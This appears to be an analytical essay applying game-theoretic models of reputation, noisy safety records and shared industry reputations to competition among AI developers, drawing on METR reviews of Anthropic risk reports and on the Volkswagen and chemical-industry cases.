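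Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the space race. The Soviet Union proved it was ahead by launching Sputnik in October 1957. The United States was close behind, and it revived a delayed programme and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race.

Their account of the missile race is less convincing. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", without demonstrating any such arsenal, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had backed up the claim. But the Soviet Union had only four of these missiles in 1961, so it could not have done so. The United States had 40 when it learned this, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of being behind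 cannot explain most of the build-up, because it came after the Americans knew they were ahead.

### Warnings that rivals doubt

The rival in Ding's model never has to question whether a warning is true. That question is the main difficulty in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Two developers each have a private system for detecting danger, and they decide whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. Each has a reason to exaggerate the danger, since an alarmed competitor might slow down, so evidence of a real danger can look like manipulation.

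The model has two main results. First, developers may be so afraid of losing their position that they set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. Second, a developer that selects evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in everything it shares.

A warning is much weaker evidence of danger if the developer may have chosen which test results to publish. Suppose a dangerous model fails a test 60 percent of the time and a safe model 10 percent of the time, and the rival initially puts the chance of danger at 20 percent. If the developer runs one test, announced in advance, and the model fails, the rival's estimate rises to 60 percent. Now suppose the rival thinks the developer may have run ten independent tests of this kind and published only a failure. A safe model would fail at least one of them 65 percent of the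 time, so the same published result raises the estimate to only about 28 percent. An honest developer that ran a single test is doubted just as much if its rival cannot tell how many it ran. A record of announcing tests beforehand and publishing every result would make the developer's warnings more convincing, whatever that record revealed about its progress.

A rival can doubt that a system is dangerous and still believe that it is advanced. A competitor that dismissed Anthropic's Mythos warning as marketing could still have believed the benchmark results. In the example above, a rival that dismisses the danger no longer subtracts 3 from its payoff for the extra risk. It accelerates if it thinks the chance that the developer is advanced is above 20 percent, while a rival that accepts the warning accelerates only above 50 percent. A warning with convincing performance figures and weak evidence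 of harm is therefore especially likely to make rivals accelerate.

According to *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Such a rival probably has a model nearly as capable as the developer's. In Kocourek's patent race, a competitor in this position works harder when it learns that it is level. A warning is more likely to discourage a rival that is far behind, but that rival is less able to check it. Outside evaluators that both sides trust could confirm the danger to such a rival without publishing performance figures.

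Even a rival that fully accepts the danger may not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone a larger one would be worse than they had thought. In the paper's model of a winner-takes-all race to AGI, the warning changes little, because each side still expects to lose almost everything if the other gets there first. It can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a side thinks its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 percent chance. If its estimate of the harm rises from 10 to 20, its expected loss grows by 1 if it deploys first and by 2 if the rival does. This gives it more reason to go first, and a rival equally confident in its own work has the same incentive.

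## Theory: what noise in the record changes

In most of these models, a rival sees exactly what a developer does, even if it finds out late. Real safety records are a less accurate guide to conduct, because a careful developer's tests can miss a fault and a careless developer can be lucky. Rivals also learn about a developer from leaks, accidents and audits. This outside news arrives whether or not the developer spends anything on safety, and it affects reputation differently from the safety record.

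### How fast belief moves

A release counts as clean if nobody later finds a serious fault or a skipped test. Suppose a careful developer has a clean release 90 percent of the time and a careless one 60 percent. Each clean release then multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by 90/60, or 1.5. A rival that initially puts the probability that the developer is careful at 20 percent, or odds of one to four, raises it to 46 percent after three clean releases and 56 percent after four.

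If careless developers have clean releases 82 percent of the time, a clean release is only 1.1 times as likely from a careful developer as from a careless one. The rival then needs to see 15 clean releases before it thinks the developer is more likely careful than careless. At four major releases a year, that takes almost four years. Even a careful developer has only about a one-in-five chance of 15 clean releases in a row.

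A bad release changes beliefs more than a clean one. In the 90 and 60 percent case, careless developers have bad releases four times as often as careful ones, so a single bad release lowers the rival's belief that the developer is careful from 56 percent to 24 percent. The belief stays above zero because careful developers have bad releases too, whereas in the chain-store game a single accommodation reduces it to zero.

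The evidence gets weaker if careless developers sometimes imitate careful ones. In the next table, a careless developer takes full care on some share of its releases, and the rival knows this share.

| Share of releases on which careless developers take full care | Their clean releases | Clean releases needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 4 |
| A quarter | 67.5% | 5 |
| Half | 75% | 8 |
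| Four fifths | 84% | 21 |
| All | 90% | No number is enough |

Careless developers have more reason to imitate careful ones when rivals respond more to a clean record. This makes releases safer, but it leaves rivals knowing little about what a developer would do when being careful means giving up a lot.

### What a reputation is worth when conduct is seen with error

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) uses a small game that fits this situation if we relabel the moves. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first, then the rival's.

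| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The developer always gains 1 by cutting corners. The rival wants to hold back if it thinks the developer is more than 50 percent likely to take care. If they meet once, the developer cuts corners, the rival races, and each gets 1. A developer that could bind itself to take care would get 2.

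Suppose the developer faces a long series of rivals, each of which decides once and sees only whether earlier releases were clean, and everyone knows that the developer is sane. Cutting corners gains it 1 and raises the chance of a bad release from 10 to 40 percent. Care is therefore worthwhile only if later rivals respond to each bad release by racing often enough that the developer loses at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3. But a careful developer also has a bad release one time in ten, so it loses at least 0.33 per release on average and can earn at most 1.67, however patient it is.

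This ceiling on the developer's payoff disappears if rivals think there is even a small chance that the developer always takes care. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, show that a very patient player then earns close to what it could get by publicly committing, which is a payoff of 2 here. If the developer always takes care, rivals that expect it to cut corners can be wrong only so many times before they change their expectations.

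That can still take a long time. With these numbers, a developer that always takes care can expect rivals to race on at most about 22 releases if their prior is 20 percent, and on at most about 64 if it is 1 percent. A firm with thousands of similar releases ahead can ignore that delay, but it matters to a developer that expects the race to be decided within a few years.

Fudenberg and Levine's result also requires that observers can eventually tell one kind of conduct from another by its visible outcomes. This condition may not hold for safety work against a danger that has not yet appeared, because careful and careless developers have the same clean record until it does.

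### Why reputations fade

Cripps and colleagues prove that a sane player cannot keep such a reputation forever. If rivals were certain that even a sane developer would take care, they would attribute a bad release to luck and their beliefs would not change, so the developer would lose nothing by cutting corners. In equilibrium it must therefore cut corners some of the time, and rivals gradually learn from its record that it is sane.

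A developer is most tempted to cut corners when its reputation is best, because a bad release then does the least damage. With the original rates, a bad release lowers a developer's reputation from 56 to 24 percent, but only from 99 to 96 percent. If a developer at 99 percent began cutting corners on every release, its reputation would take about 15 releases on average to fall to 50 percent. A reputation can last when rivals see conduct perfectly, because a single lapse exposes the developer.

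This result is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's because the two apply to different stages. A patient developer can earn most of the value of its reputation early and lose it later, so rivals that meet it late are less likely to face a careful developer. Cripps and colleagues point out that an outsider often doesn't know how old a relationship is, and so can't tell which stage it has reached.

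A reputation can last if taking care is the developer's best choice on each release anyway, for example because customers pay enough for it. It can also last if the developer's type may change, say with a new chief executive or owner, because rivals then never finish learning what type the developer is. Cripps and colleagues think models of long-run reputation need some source of new doubt like this.

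A reputation can also last because rivals are less sophisticated. Jehiel and Samuelson (2011), in *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning*, assume that observers know how often each type behaves well on average but don't notice that a sane player varies its conduct with its record. Such observers may never learn which type they face. After an opening phase, the sane player behaves well when its record is getting weak and cuts corners when its record is stronger than it needs. A rival that judges a developer by its average record could be fooled in the same way, especially if the developer cuts corners on the releases that matter most.

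### News the developer does not control

In Dilmé and Kolb's model, entrants see every fight perfectly, but they also receive a public signal about the incumbent's type at the end of each period. The equilibrium has two reputation cutoffs in each period. A sane incumbent always fights if its reputation is above the higher cutoff, and below it fights just often enough for a fight to raise its reputation to that cutoff. Entrants stay out if the incumbent's reputation is above the lower cutoff. The lower cutoff equals the higher one multiplied by *k*/(*c* + *k*), where *k* is an entrant's gain in a shared market and *c* is its loss in a fight. Both cutoffs rise as the last period approaches, so deterrence weakens.

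In the numerical example, the signal comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 1 for the always-fight type and 0 for the sane type. One signal is poor evidence, since about 40 percent of the signals from a sane incumbent look more like those of the always-fight type. Many signals together are better evidence. If the believed probability that a sane incumbent is the always-fight type starts at 50 percent, and the incumbent never has to fight, 20 signals would typically lower that probability to about 8 percent.

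A longer game gives the incumbent more future profit to protect, but also gives entrants more time to find out what it is. Dilmé and Kolb prove that full deterrence survives in very long games only if a fight costs no more than

δ E[(1 − δ^(τ−1))/(1 − δ)] *v*.

Here *v* is the incumbent's gain when an entrant stays out, and δ is its discount factor. A fight multiplies a low reputation by up to (*c* + *k*)/*k*, and τ is the number of periods before outside news returns the reputation to its level before the fight. E is the average for a sane incumbent. The threshold is thus the value of the periods without entry that result from one fight.

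The next table gives approximate thresholds for the payoffs in their example, where *k*, *c* and *v* are all 1 and δ is 0.95.

| Standard deviation of the signal | Signals that point the wrong way | Highest cost of a fight with full deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 45% | 9.5 |
| No news | – | 19 |

In the example, a fight costs 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the cost is slightly above the threshold. If the prior is low enough, the first entrant therefore enters however long the game is. More patience raises the threshold, but only to about 7, even if the incumbent values future profits as highly as present ones. Without news, the threshold would have no limit. The threshold also rises if entrants lose more in a fight or gain less from a shared market.

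Leaks, accidents and audits could affect a safety record the way these signals affect the incumbent's reputation. A developer that is less committed to safety than it looks would lose reputation between releases and have less reason to spend money repairing it. A careful developer would benefit, because accurate news would raise its reputation without any spending on its part. Its clean record might also become better evidence of care, since careless developers would gain less by imitating it. So for a rival that needs reassurance, outside news is probably more useful than another release by a developer that might be pretending.

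### When a commitment is seen with error

Milgrom and Roberts's always-fight type may be a firm that committed itself in advance. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a profit-seeking firm would choose to make such a commitment. In their model, the incumbent has a small chance of being able to commit at the outset to a plan for every market. Entrants see each fight perfectly but have a slight chance of misreading the plan. In the only equilibrium, no incumbent plans to fight and every entrant comes in, as Selten predicted.

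To see why, suppose that the equilibrium plan includes some fights and that the last is in town 15 of 20. Entrants know this plan, so if they observe a different one, they attribute the difference to error. An incumbent that cannot commit announces the same plan and follows it through town 14, so competitor 15 has learned nothing about which type of incumbent it faces. It enters because its prior probability that the incumbent is committed is low. The committed incumbent must then fight at a loss without deterring anyone, since the last five competitors will enter anyway. It would have done better to leave that fight out of the plan. The same reasoning then rules out each earlier fight in turn.

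Any sufficiently small error has this effect, provided that it can produce any observation. The result depends on excluding commitments to fight at random. In a related model where firms can make such commitments, some equilibria preserve the value of commitment. The argument also doesn't apply to an incumbent that simply likes fighting, so Kreps and Wilson's result stands for that type. Among AI developers, the equivalent of that incumbent is a company whose leaders would test every model out of conviction, unlike one that adopted a testing rule to impress its rivals. If rivals dismiss as a misunderstanding any sign that the second company has dropped its rule, it has no reason to keep the rule.

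### When looking careful makes advice worthless

Concern for reputation usually makes a sane player act more like the type it wants to resemble. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), that concern instead eliminates all the gains the player and its customers could have made from each other.

In their example, each motorist's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later motorists see which repair the mechanic made, but not whether it was the right one. An honest mechanic has the same interests as the customers, but motorists think there is a small chance that the mechanic is a bad one who replaces every engine.

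Suppose a motorist gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. If good mechanics are always honest, the motorist will hire a mechanic unless the chance that he is bad is above two thirds. A bad mechanic replaces engines twice as often as an honest one, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. If motorists initially put that chance at 1 percent, seven replacements in a row raise it to 56 percent. An eighth raises it to 72 percent, which is above the threshold, so motorists stop hiring him.

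After seven engine replacements, an honest mechanic whose next customer also needs a new engine is tempted to do a tune-up instead. A tune-up is the wrong repair, but it proves that the mechanic is not the bad type. Motorists foresee this and stop hiring the mechanic after seven replacements. The temptation then arises after six, and the same reasoning applies to each smaller number. As a result, a patient honest mechanic earns almost nothing, although honest repair would have been an equilibrium if motorists had not suspected that the mechanic might be bad.

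*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) gives more general conditions for this to happen. Observers must be able to walk away, and if they do, the expert's conduct must stay hidden. Honest conduct must sometimes look bad, and some dishonest act must make looking bad less likely. Letting customers find out later whether the repair was right solves the problem only if this information is perfectly accurate. The effect disappears if observers think it likely enough that the expert is committed to honesty.

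An AI developer could face a similar temptation if observers suspected it of being a reckless type that releases every model without a warning or delay. A careful developer that happened to build several safe models in a row would release them the same way and start to look reckless. It could show that it was careful by issuing a needless warning or delaying a safe model. Observers who expected this would give less weight to its warnings, including the true ones. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, calls this sort of wasted effort pandering.

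The effect is weaker if few models are dangerous. If half of all models call for a warning, each release without one doubles the odds that the developer is reckless, as in the mechanic example. If only one in ten does, each release without a warning raises those odds by about 11 percent, so a careful developer can go much longer before it is tempted.

A complete collapse also seems unlikely, because rivals cannot walk away as motorists can. They see the developer's next release whether or not they believed its last warning. They also expect to be around for years, and Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives. Short memories would help little. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, motorists who remember only a few recent repairs no longer tempt the mechanic to mislead them, but they also learn too little to use the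 reputation. A milder version, in which a developer issues some warnings mainly for show and readers discount all its warnings a little, remains plausible for AI.

### How accurate AI safety records are

The best evidence on the accuracy of safety records concerns Anthropic, largely because it has published long risk reports and let METR review them. A developer that publishes less gives reviewers less to correct, so the errors found in Anthropic's record are weak evidence of whether it is worse than its competitors'.

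One lapse stayed out of the public record for months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on the contractor chats. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with this safeguard, and lasted until April 2026. A rival judging Anthropic's record during those eleven months would have counted releases as clean when they were not.

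Hidden lapses can slow learning considerably. Suppose half of all bad releases look clean to outsiders. In the original example, careful developers' releases then look clean 95 percent of the time and careless developers' releases 80 percent. A rival who starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a developer is careful needs to see nine apparently clean releases, instead of four, before that estimate passes 50 percent.

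The August report also contained a judgment that outsiders could not check. Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models covered by the report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

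The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. A record that shows only whether a developer is above or below a threshold can therefore be wrong even if the developer's estimate is honest and nearly right. Successive reports are also hard to compare because the thresholds can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since the previous report.

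In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions and explain where they mattered, but it acknowledged, according to Brinsa, that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

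The redactions address the problem of pursuit, because details that would help a rival judge how careful Anthropic is might also reveal how fast it is advancing. Rivals therefore get a noisier record than evaluators do. The noise could protect Anthropic's lead, but it also limits how much the record can reassure anyone.

METR has accepted different terms for different reviews:

- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report.
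- METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from the cases it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.
- In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026), the evaluators still objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.
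- For the Claude Mythos 5.1 model in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.
- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but kept their conclusions.

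A developer's right to veto reviews weakens the evidence even if the developer never uses it. Rivals cannot tell whether the developer has suppressed critical reviews, just as they cannot tell how many tests preceded a published warning. In November, METR had the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether they mattered, which removes part of this doubt. Rivals can know when something is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what it means.

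## Shared records: theory and the experience of other industries

Observers sometimes judge several developers together, because they cannot tell which one they are learning about or don't try to. One company's carelessness then harms the others, and its care benefits them.

### How developers come to share a record

One cause of a shared record is an incident that nobody can trace to a particular company. A hospital may find out that criminals used AI to break into its network but never learn which company's model they used. Even when observers know which company was responsible, they may think less of AI companies in general, because they know little about each one or assume that they are all alike.

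People who live close to a company seem more likely to judge it separately from its industry. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada measured public opinion at different distances from its chemical plants. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that people within six kilometres held opinions about Dow in particular. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) describes similar results from American polls, in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between individual companies and the chemical industry as a whole.

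A rival developer is more like the near neighbours. It reads other developers' technical reports, hires their former staff and usually hears which company had an incident. Voters, legislators and most customers are further away and know less about individual developers. A shared record is therefore more likely to affect a rival through new laws or lost customers than by changing what it believes about a particular developer.

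### One incident among five developers

Suppose five developers each release a model. As in the earlier example, a careful developer has a clean release 90 percent of the time and a careless one 60 percent. Observers know that four of the developers are careful and think there is a 50 percent chance that the fifth is. If they trace an incident to the fifth developer, that estimate falls to 20 percent, because a careless developer is four times as likely to cause one.

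Now suppose they learn only whether any of the five releases went wrong. The chance that at least one did is 41 percent if the fifth developer is careful (1 − 0.9⁵) and 61 percent if it is careless (1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.6). An incident is therefore weaker evidence than before, and the belief falls only to about 40 percent. If there is no incident, all five releases were clean, so the belief rises to 60 percent, just as it would if observers had seen the fifth developer's release separately.

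The next table shows what the fifth developer gains by taking care. The middle columns give the average belief, after the release, that it is careful.

| What observers learn | If it takes care | If it cuts corners | Gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which releases went wrong | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| Only whether any release went wrong | 52% | 48% | 4 points |

If each percentage point is worth $10 million to the developer, it would pay up to $120 million for care in the first case and about $39 million in the second. The gain shrinks as more developers share the record, from about 8 points with two developers to less than 2 with ten. If observers knew that four of five developers were careless, the fifth would gain only 0.4 points by taking care, because there would probably be an incident anyway.

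A shared record also spreads the damage from an incident. Suppose observers are equally unsure about all five developers and cannot trace an incident to any one of them. Their belief in each developer then falls from 50 to about 47 percent, so the developer that caused the incident bears only a fifth of the total loss.

When observers can trace incidents to the company responsible, careful developers do better and careless ones do worse. Careful developers therefore have a selfish reason to support incident reports that name the company.

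### Why a bad group record can last

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) was a first attempt to model a group's reputation as an aggregate of its members' individual reputations. An earlier working paper with the same title (Tirole, 1993) uses corruption as the main example. Honest members of the group never cheat, dishonest ones always do, and opportunists weigh the gain from cheating against the loss of future trust. Each period, every member meets a new partner, who can offer valuable work or a less valuable task that cheating would harm less. The partner may discover that the member has cheated before, but doesn't know how long the member has been in the group. A partner who finds no past cheating has to rely partly on how the group as a whole behaves.

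In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 30 are honest, 20 are dishonest and 50 are opportunists. Every year a tenth of them leave, and newcomers with the same mix of types replace them. Partners discover past cheating half the time and offer valuable work only if they think the chance of honest conduct is at least 75 percent.

If the opportunists behave well, 80 companies are honest in practice. Of the 20 cheats, two are new and have not cheated yet, and nine of the other 18 have not been caught, so 11 look clean. A company that looks clean will then behave honestly with probability 80/91, or 88 percent, and partners trust it. If the opportunists all cheat, the probability is only 44 percent, so partners trust nobody. An opportunist then gains nothing by behaving well, so it might as well cheat.

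The outcome with trust is an equilibrium only if cheating costs an opportunist more than it brings. When the chance of discovery doesn't depend on how often a company has cheated, this requires

*G* < *x*δ(*B* − *b*).

Here *G* is the yearly gain from cheating, *x* is the chance that a partner discovers past cheating, δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's, and *B* − *b* is a company's yearly gain from being trusted. If *G* is 3, *x* is 0.5, δ is 0.85 and *B* − *b* is 10, the right side is 4.25, which is more than *G*, so opportunists stay honest. If *x* were below about 35 percent, opportunists would cheat even when partners trusted them. If *x* were above about 95 percent, the outcome without trust would disappear, because partners could pick out the honest companies.

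A group can get stuck in the bad outcome after a single bad year. Suppose an unusual temptation makes every opportunist cheat once. Partners may now discover this at any time, so these companies have less to lose and keep cheating. The following year, even if every new opportunist behaves well, a company that looks clean has only a 51 percent chance of being honest. That chance rises as the old cheats leave, but it doesn't pass 75 percent until the tenth year.

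A new opportunist therefore expects at least nine years of distrust. Cheating through those years is worth about 15.4 to it today, while the trust it risks losing from the tenth year onwards is worth at most 7.7. So it cheats too, and the next year's newcomers face the same choice. The group never recovers, even though the temptation lasted only one year and almost all the companies that gave in to it eventually leave. Forcing everyone to behave well for a year would not help, because the wait for trust would still be too long.

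This trap probably matters less for AI developers. It depends on partners not knowing how many chances to cheat a company has had, but anyone can look up when an AI company was founded and which models it has released. A new developer can at least show that it had nothing to do with an old scandal.

Tirole also considers a case in which customers see only a firm's average quality and never learn which worker made a faulty product. The workers then have a reason to be careful only because the firm may find out and dismiss them. Similarly, if the public cannot trace incidents to individual AI developers, careful conduct has to depend on someone better informed who can penalise the developer responsible.

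### When sharing a record helps

A shared record doesn't always weaken incentives. *The benefit of collective reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2019) compares two firms that sell under a common brand with the same firms selling separately. Customers cannot see how much either firm invests in quality, and under the common brand they cannot tell the firms apart. In the long run, the common brand lets each firm free-ride on the other's investment instead of making its own. In the short run, it reduces the temptation to exploit a good reputation by investing less. Which effect is stronger depends on what customers believe at the start and what they can observe. In an earlier draft, Neeman, Öry and Yu (2016) found that a common brand can give stronger incentives when the main concern is quality control and the brand's initial reputation is low.

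One likely reason is that developers are most tempted to cut corners when their reputation is nearly perfect, and a shared reputation is less likely to become nearly perfect. A careful developer has a 35 percent chance of ten clean releases in a row, but two careful developers have only a 12 percent chance of both doing so.

Combining records can also help observers find the source of a problem. Nocke and Strausz (2023), in *Collective Brand Reputation*, study brands whose quality depends partly on one central company and partly on many local ones, as in franchising. Pooling quality reports from every market reveals more about the central company, which gives it more reason to do well, but also allows the local companies to free-ride. An AI developer is in a similar position to the central company when many other businesses build its model into their products. A single failure could be the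 fault of the business that used the model, but the same failure in dozens of products would point to the model.

### Who pays to keep a newcomer out

Free-riding can also weaken deterrence, even when everyone knows which company did what. In the chain-store game, a single incumbent loses money in the fight and keeps all the profit from later towns. If several incumbents would profit from keeping a newcomer out, each would rather leave the fight to another.

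Suppose five incumbents each gain 40 if a newcomer stays out, and total spending of X on deterrence succeeds with probability X/(X + 10). One more unit of spending is then worth 40 × 10/(X + 10)² to each incumbent. This equals the unit's cost when X is 10, so the five together spend 10, the same amount that one would spend alone, and the newcomer stays out half the time. If they acted as one company with 200 at stake, they would spend about 35 and succeed 78 percent of the time.

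Das Varma and De Stefano (2022) point out in *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy* that a merger removes some of this free-riding. If two of the five companies in this example merged, the merged company would spend about 18, the other three would spend nothing, and the newcomer would be deterred 65 percent of the time.

Economists disagree about how common the free-rider problem is. Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, find that incumbents don't spend too little, and may even earn less by keeping the newcomer out than by letting it in. Waldman (1987), in *Noncooperative Entry Deterrence, Uncertainty, and the Free Rider Problem*, notes that such models assume everyone knows exactly how much spending is enough. If the five incumbents knew that exactly 50 would keep the newcomer out, each could pay 10. An incumbent that refused would save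 10 and lose 40. When nobody knows the exact amount, no single payment is clearly decisive. Waldman finds that this uncertainty leads to too little spending on some kinds of deterrence but not on others.

Later work has found free-riding in variants of the models that had seemed to lack it. Waldman (1991), in *The Role of Multiple Potential Entrants/Sequential Entry in Noncooperative Entry Deterrence*, shows that free-riding arises after plausible changes to two of these models. *Essays in industrial organization* includes a proof that it can arise in Gilbert and Vives's model when the incumbents' products differ. AI developers sell different products and cannot know what it would take to discourage a newcomer, so they are probably closer to the cases with free-riding.

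Incumbents can sometimes deter entry without agreeing to do so. *Oligopolistic Entry Deterrence under Incomplete Information* (Harrington, 1987) describes incumbents that charge a high price, from which a newcomer infers that the industry has high costs and stays away. Heavy safety spending by all the leading developers might persuade a newcomer that advanced AI is too expensive to build. But this would work only if the newcomer expected to bear the same costs, and a company that planned to skip safety tests would instead see a chance to undercut everyone else.

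A trade association could solve the free-rider problem by dividing the cost among its members. Das Varma and De Stefano warn that antitrust authorities would probably prosecute incumbents that coordinated in this way to keep competitors out. AI developers have to consider this risk even when they cooperate for safety reasons. Chatbot subscribers have already sued four of them over their leaders' support for a slowdown. US companies that jointly lobby for stricter rules may have legal protection, but those rules can also keep newcomers out.

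### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) examined whether other German carmakers suffered too, even though it was known that Volkswagen was responsible.

They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that the event should not have affected. They combined this with estimates of what buyers would pay for different cars. The scandal lowered the amount buyers would pay for cars from the other German manufacturers by an average of $2,057 and reduced those manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6 percent.

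The study is strong evidence that an incident can hurt companies that had no part in it, even when observers know exactly which company caused it. Buyers may have suspected the other German companies of cheating too, or German engineering may have lost some of its appeal.

Merely suspecting that developers are alike could have a large effect. Suppose observers think that two AI developers are each 50 percent likely to be careful, and that there is an 80 percent chance that both are the same type. If observers trace an incident to one developer, their estimate of the chance that it is careful falls to 20 percent. Their estimate for the second developer falls to 32 percent, before it has released anything. The second developer's drop is larger than the one from 50 to 40 percent in the untraced example, where observers had no reason to think the developers were alike.

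### The chemical industry after Bhopal

The American chemical industry tried to repair a shared record. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to King and Lenox, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, and the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 percent. The industry's main trade association, which had about 180 members, started a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Members had to adopt it to stay in the association.

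Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution or accidents. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, and in the early years the program did not require outside checks. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. They point out that antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

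The programme seems to have reduced the damage that companies did to each other's reputations. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* tracked how much an accident at one chemical company harmed others. This harm increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the companies formed a self-regulatory body.

The evidence on pollution is much less favourable. King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, and in one estimate members reduced pollution more slowly. But companies with worse pollution might have been keener to join. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, they found no statistically significant effect.

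Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this problem by looking at each company's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. If the company joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. An early version of the paper, covering 2,735 plants, found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. Later estimates covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and weighted pollution by its toxicity. Membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme, while the average plant was reducing its pollution by 4 percent a year.

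Together, these studies suggest that an industry can improve its shared reputation without improving its conduct. King and Lenox had warned that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to identify the bad members when all of them have adopted it. The studies aren't perfectly comparable, because Barnett and King studied the effects of accidents rather than pollution. An accident can destroy a company's own plant, so members may have taken more care to prevent accidents than to cut emissions.

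Responsible Care later changed its rules to require all members to obtain independent certification from 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King's research led to a similar recommendation. The more effective programmes often use outside checks and depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

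US nuclear operators had the threat of government action behind their safety programme. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to assess their plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute could give its evidence to the commission and leave any punishment to it.

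### What AI developers have in common with these industries

Like the chemical companies, AI developers could all face strict laws after a serious accident at one of them. They also write most of their own safety rules and largely assess their own compliance. A common code with no outside checks could therefore protect careless developers from blame, as the smoke-screen argument predicts, and make it harder for a careful one to stand out.

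But a few companies dominate advanced AI, which should reduce free-riding. King and Lenox, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, argue that a company as large as Du Pont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it gained by joining Responsible Care, regardless of what smaller companies did. A leading AI developer might likewise pay for safety research or incident reporting that benefits everyone. A small developer with one product loses less from new laws and gains more from a quick release.

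The nuclear comparison is weaker. American nuclear operators in 1979 mostly sold electricity in their own territories, so an operator that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to the others, but an AI developer that withholds a model may well lose customers to a rival. The operators also answered to one national regulator, whereas the leading AI developers are in several countries, and no single government can shut them all down.

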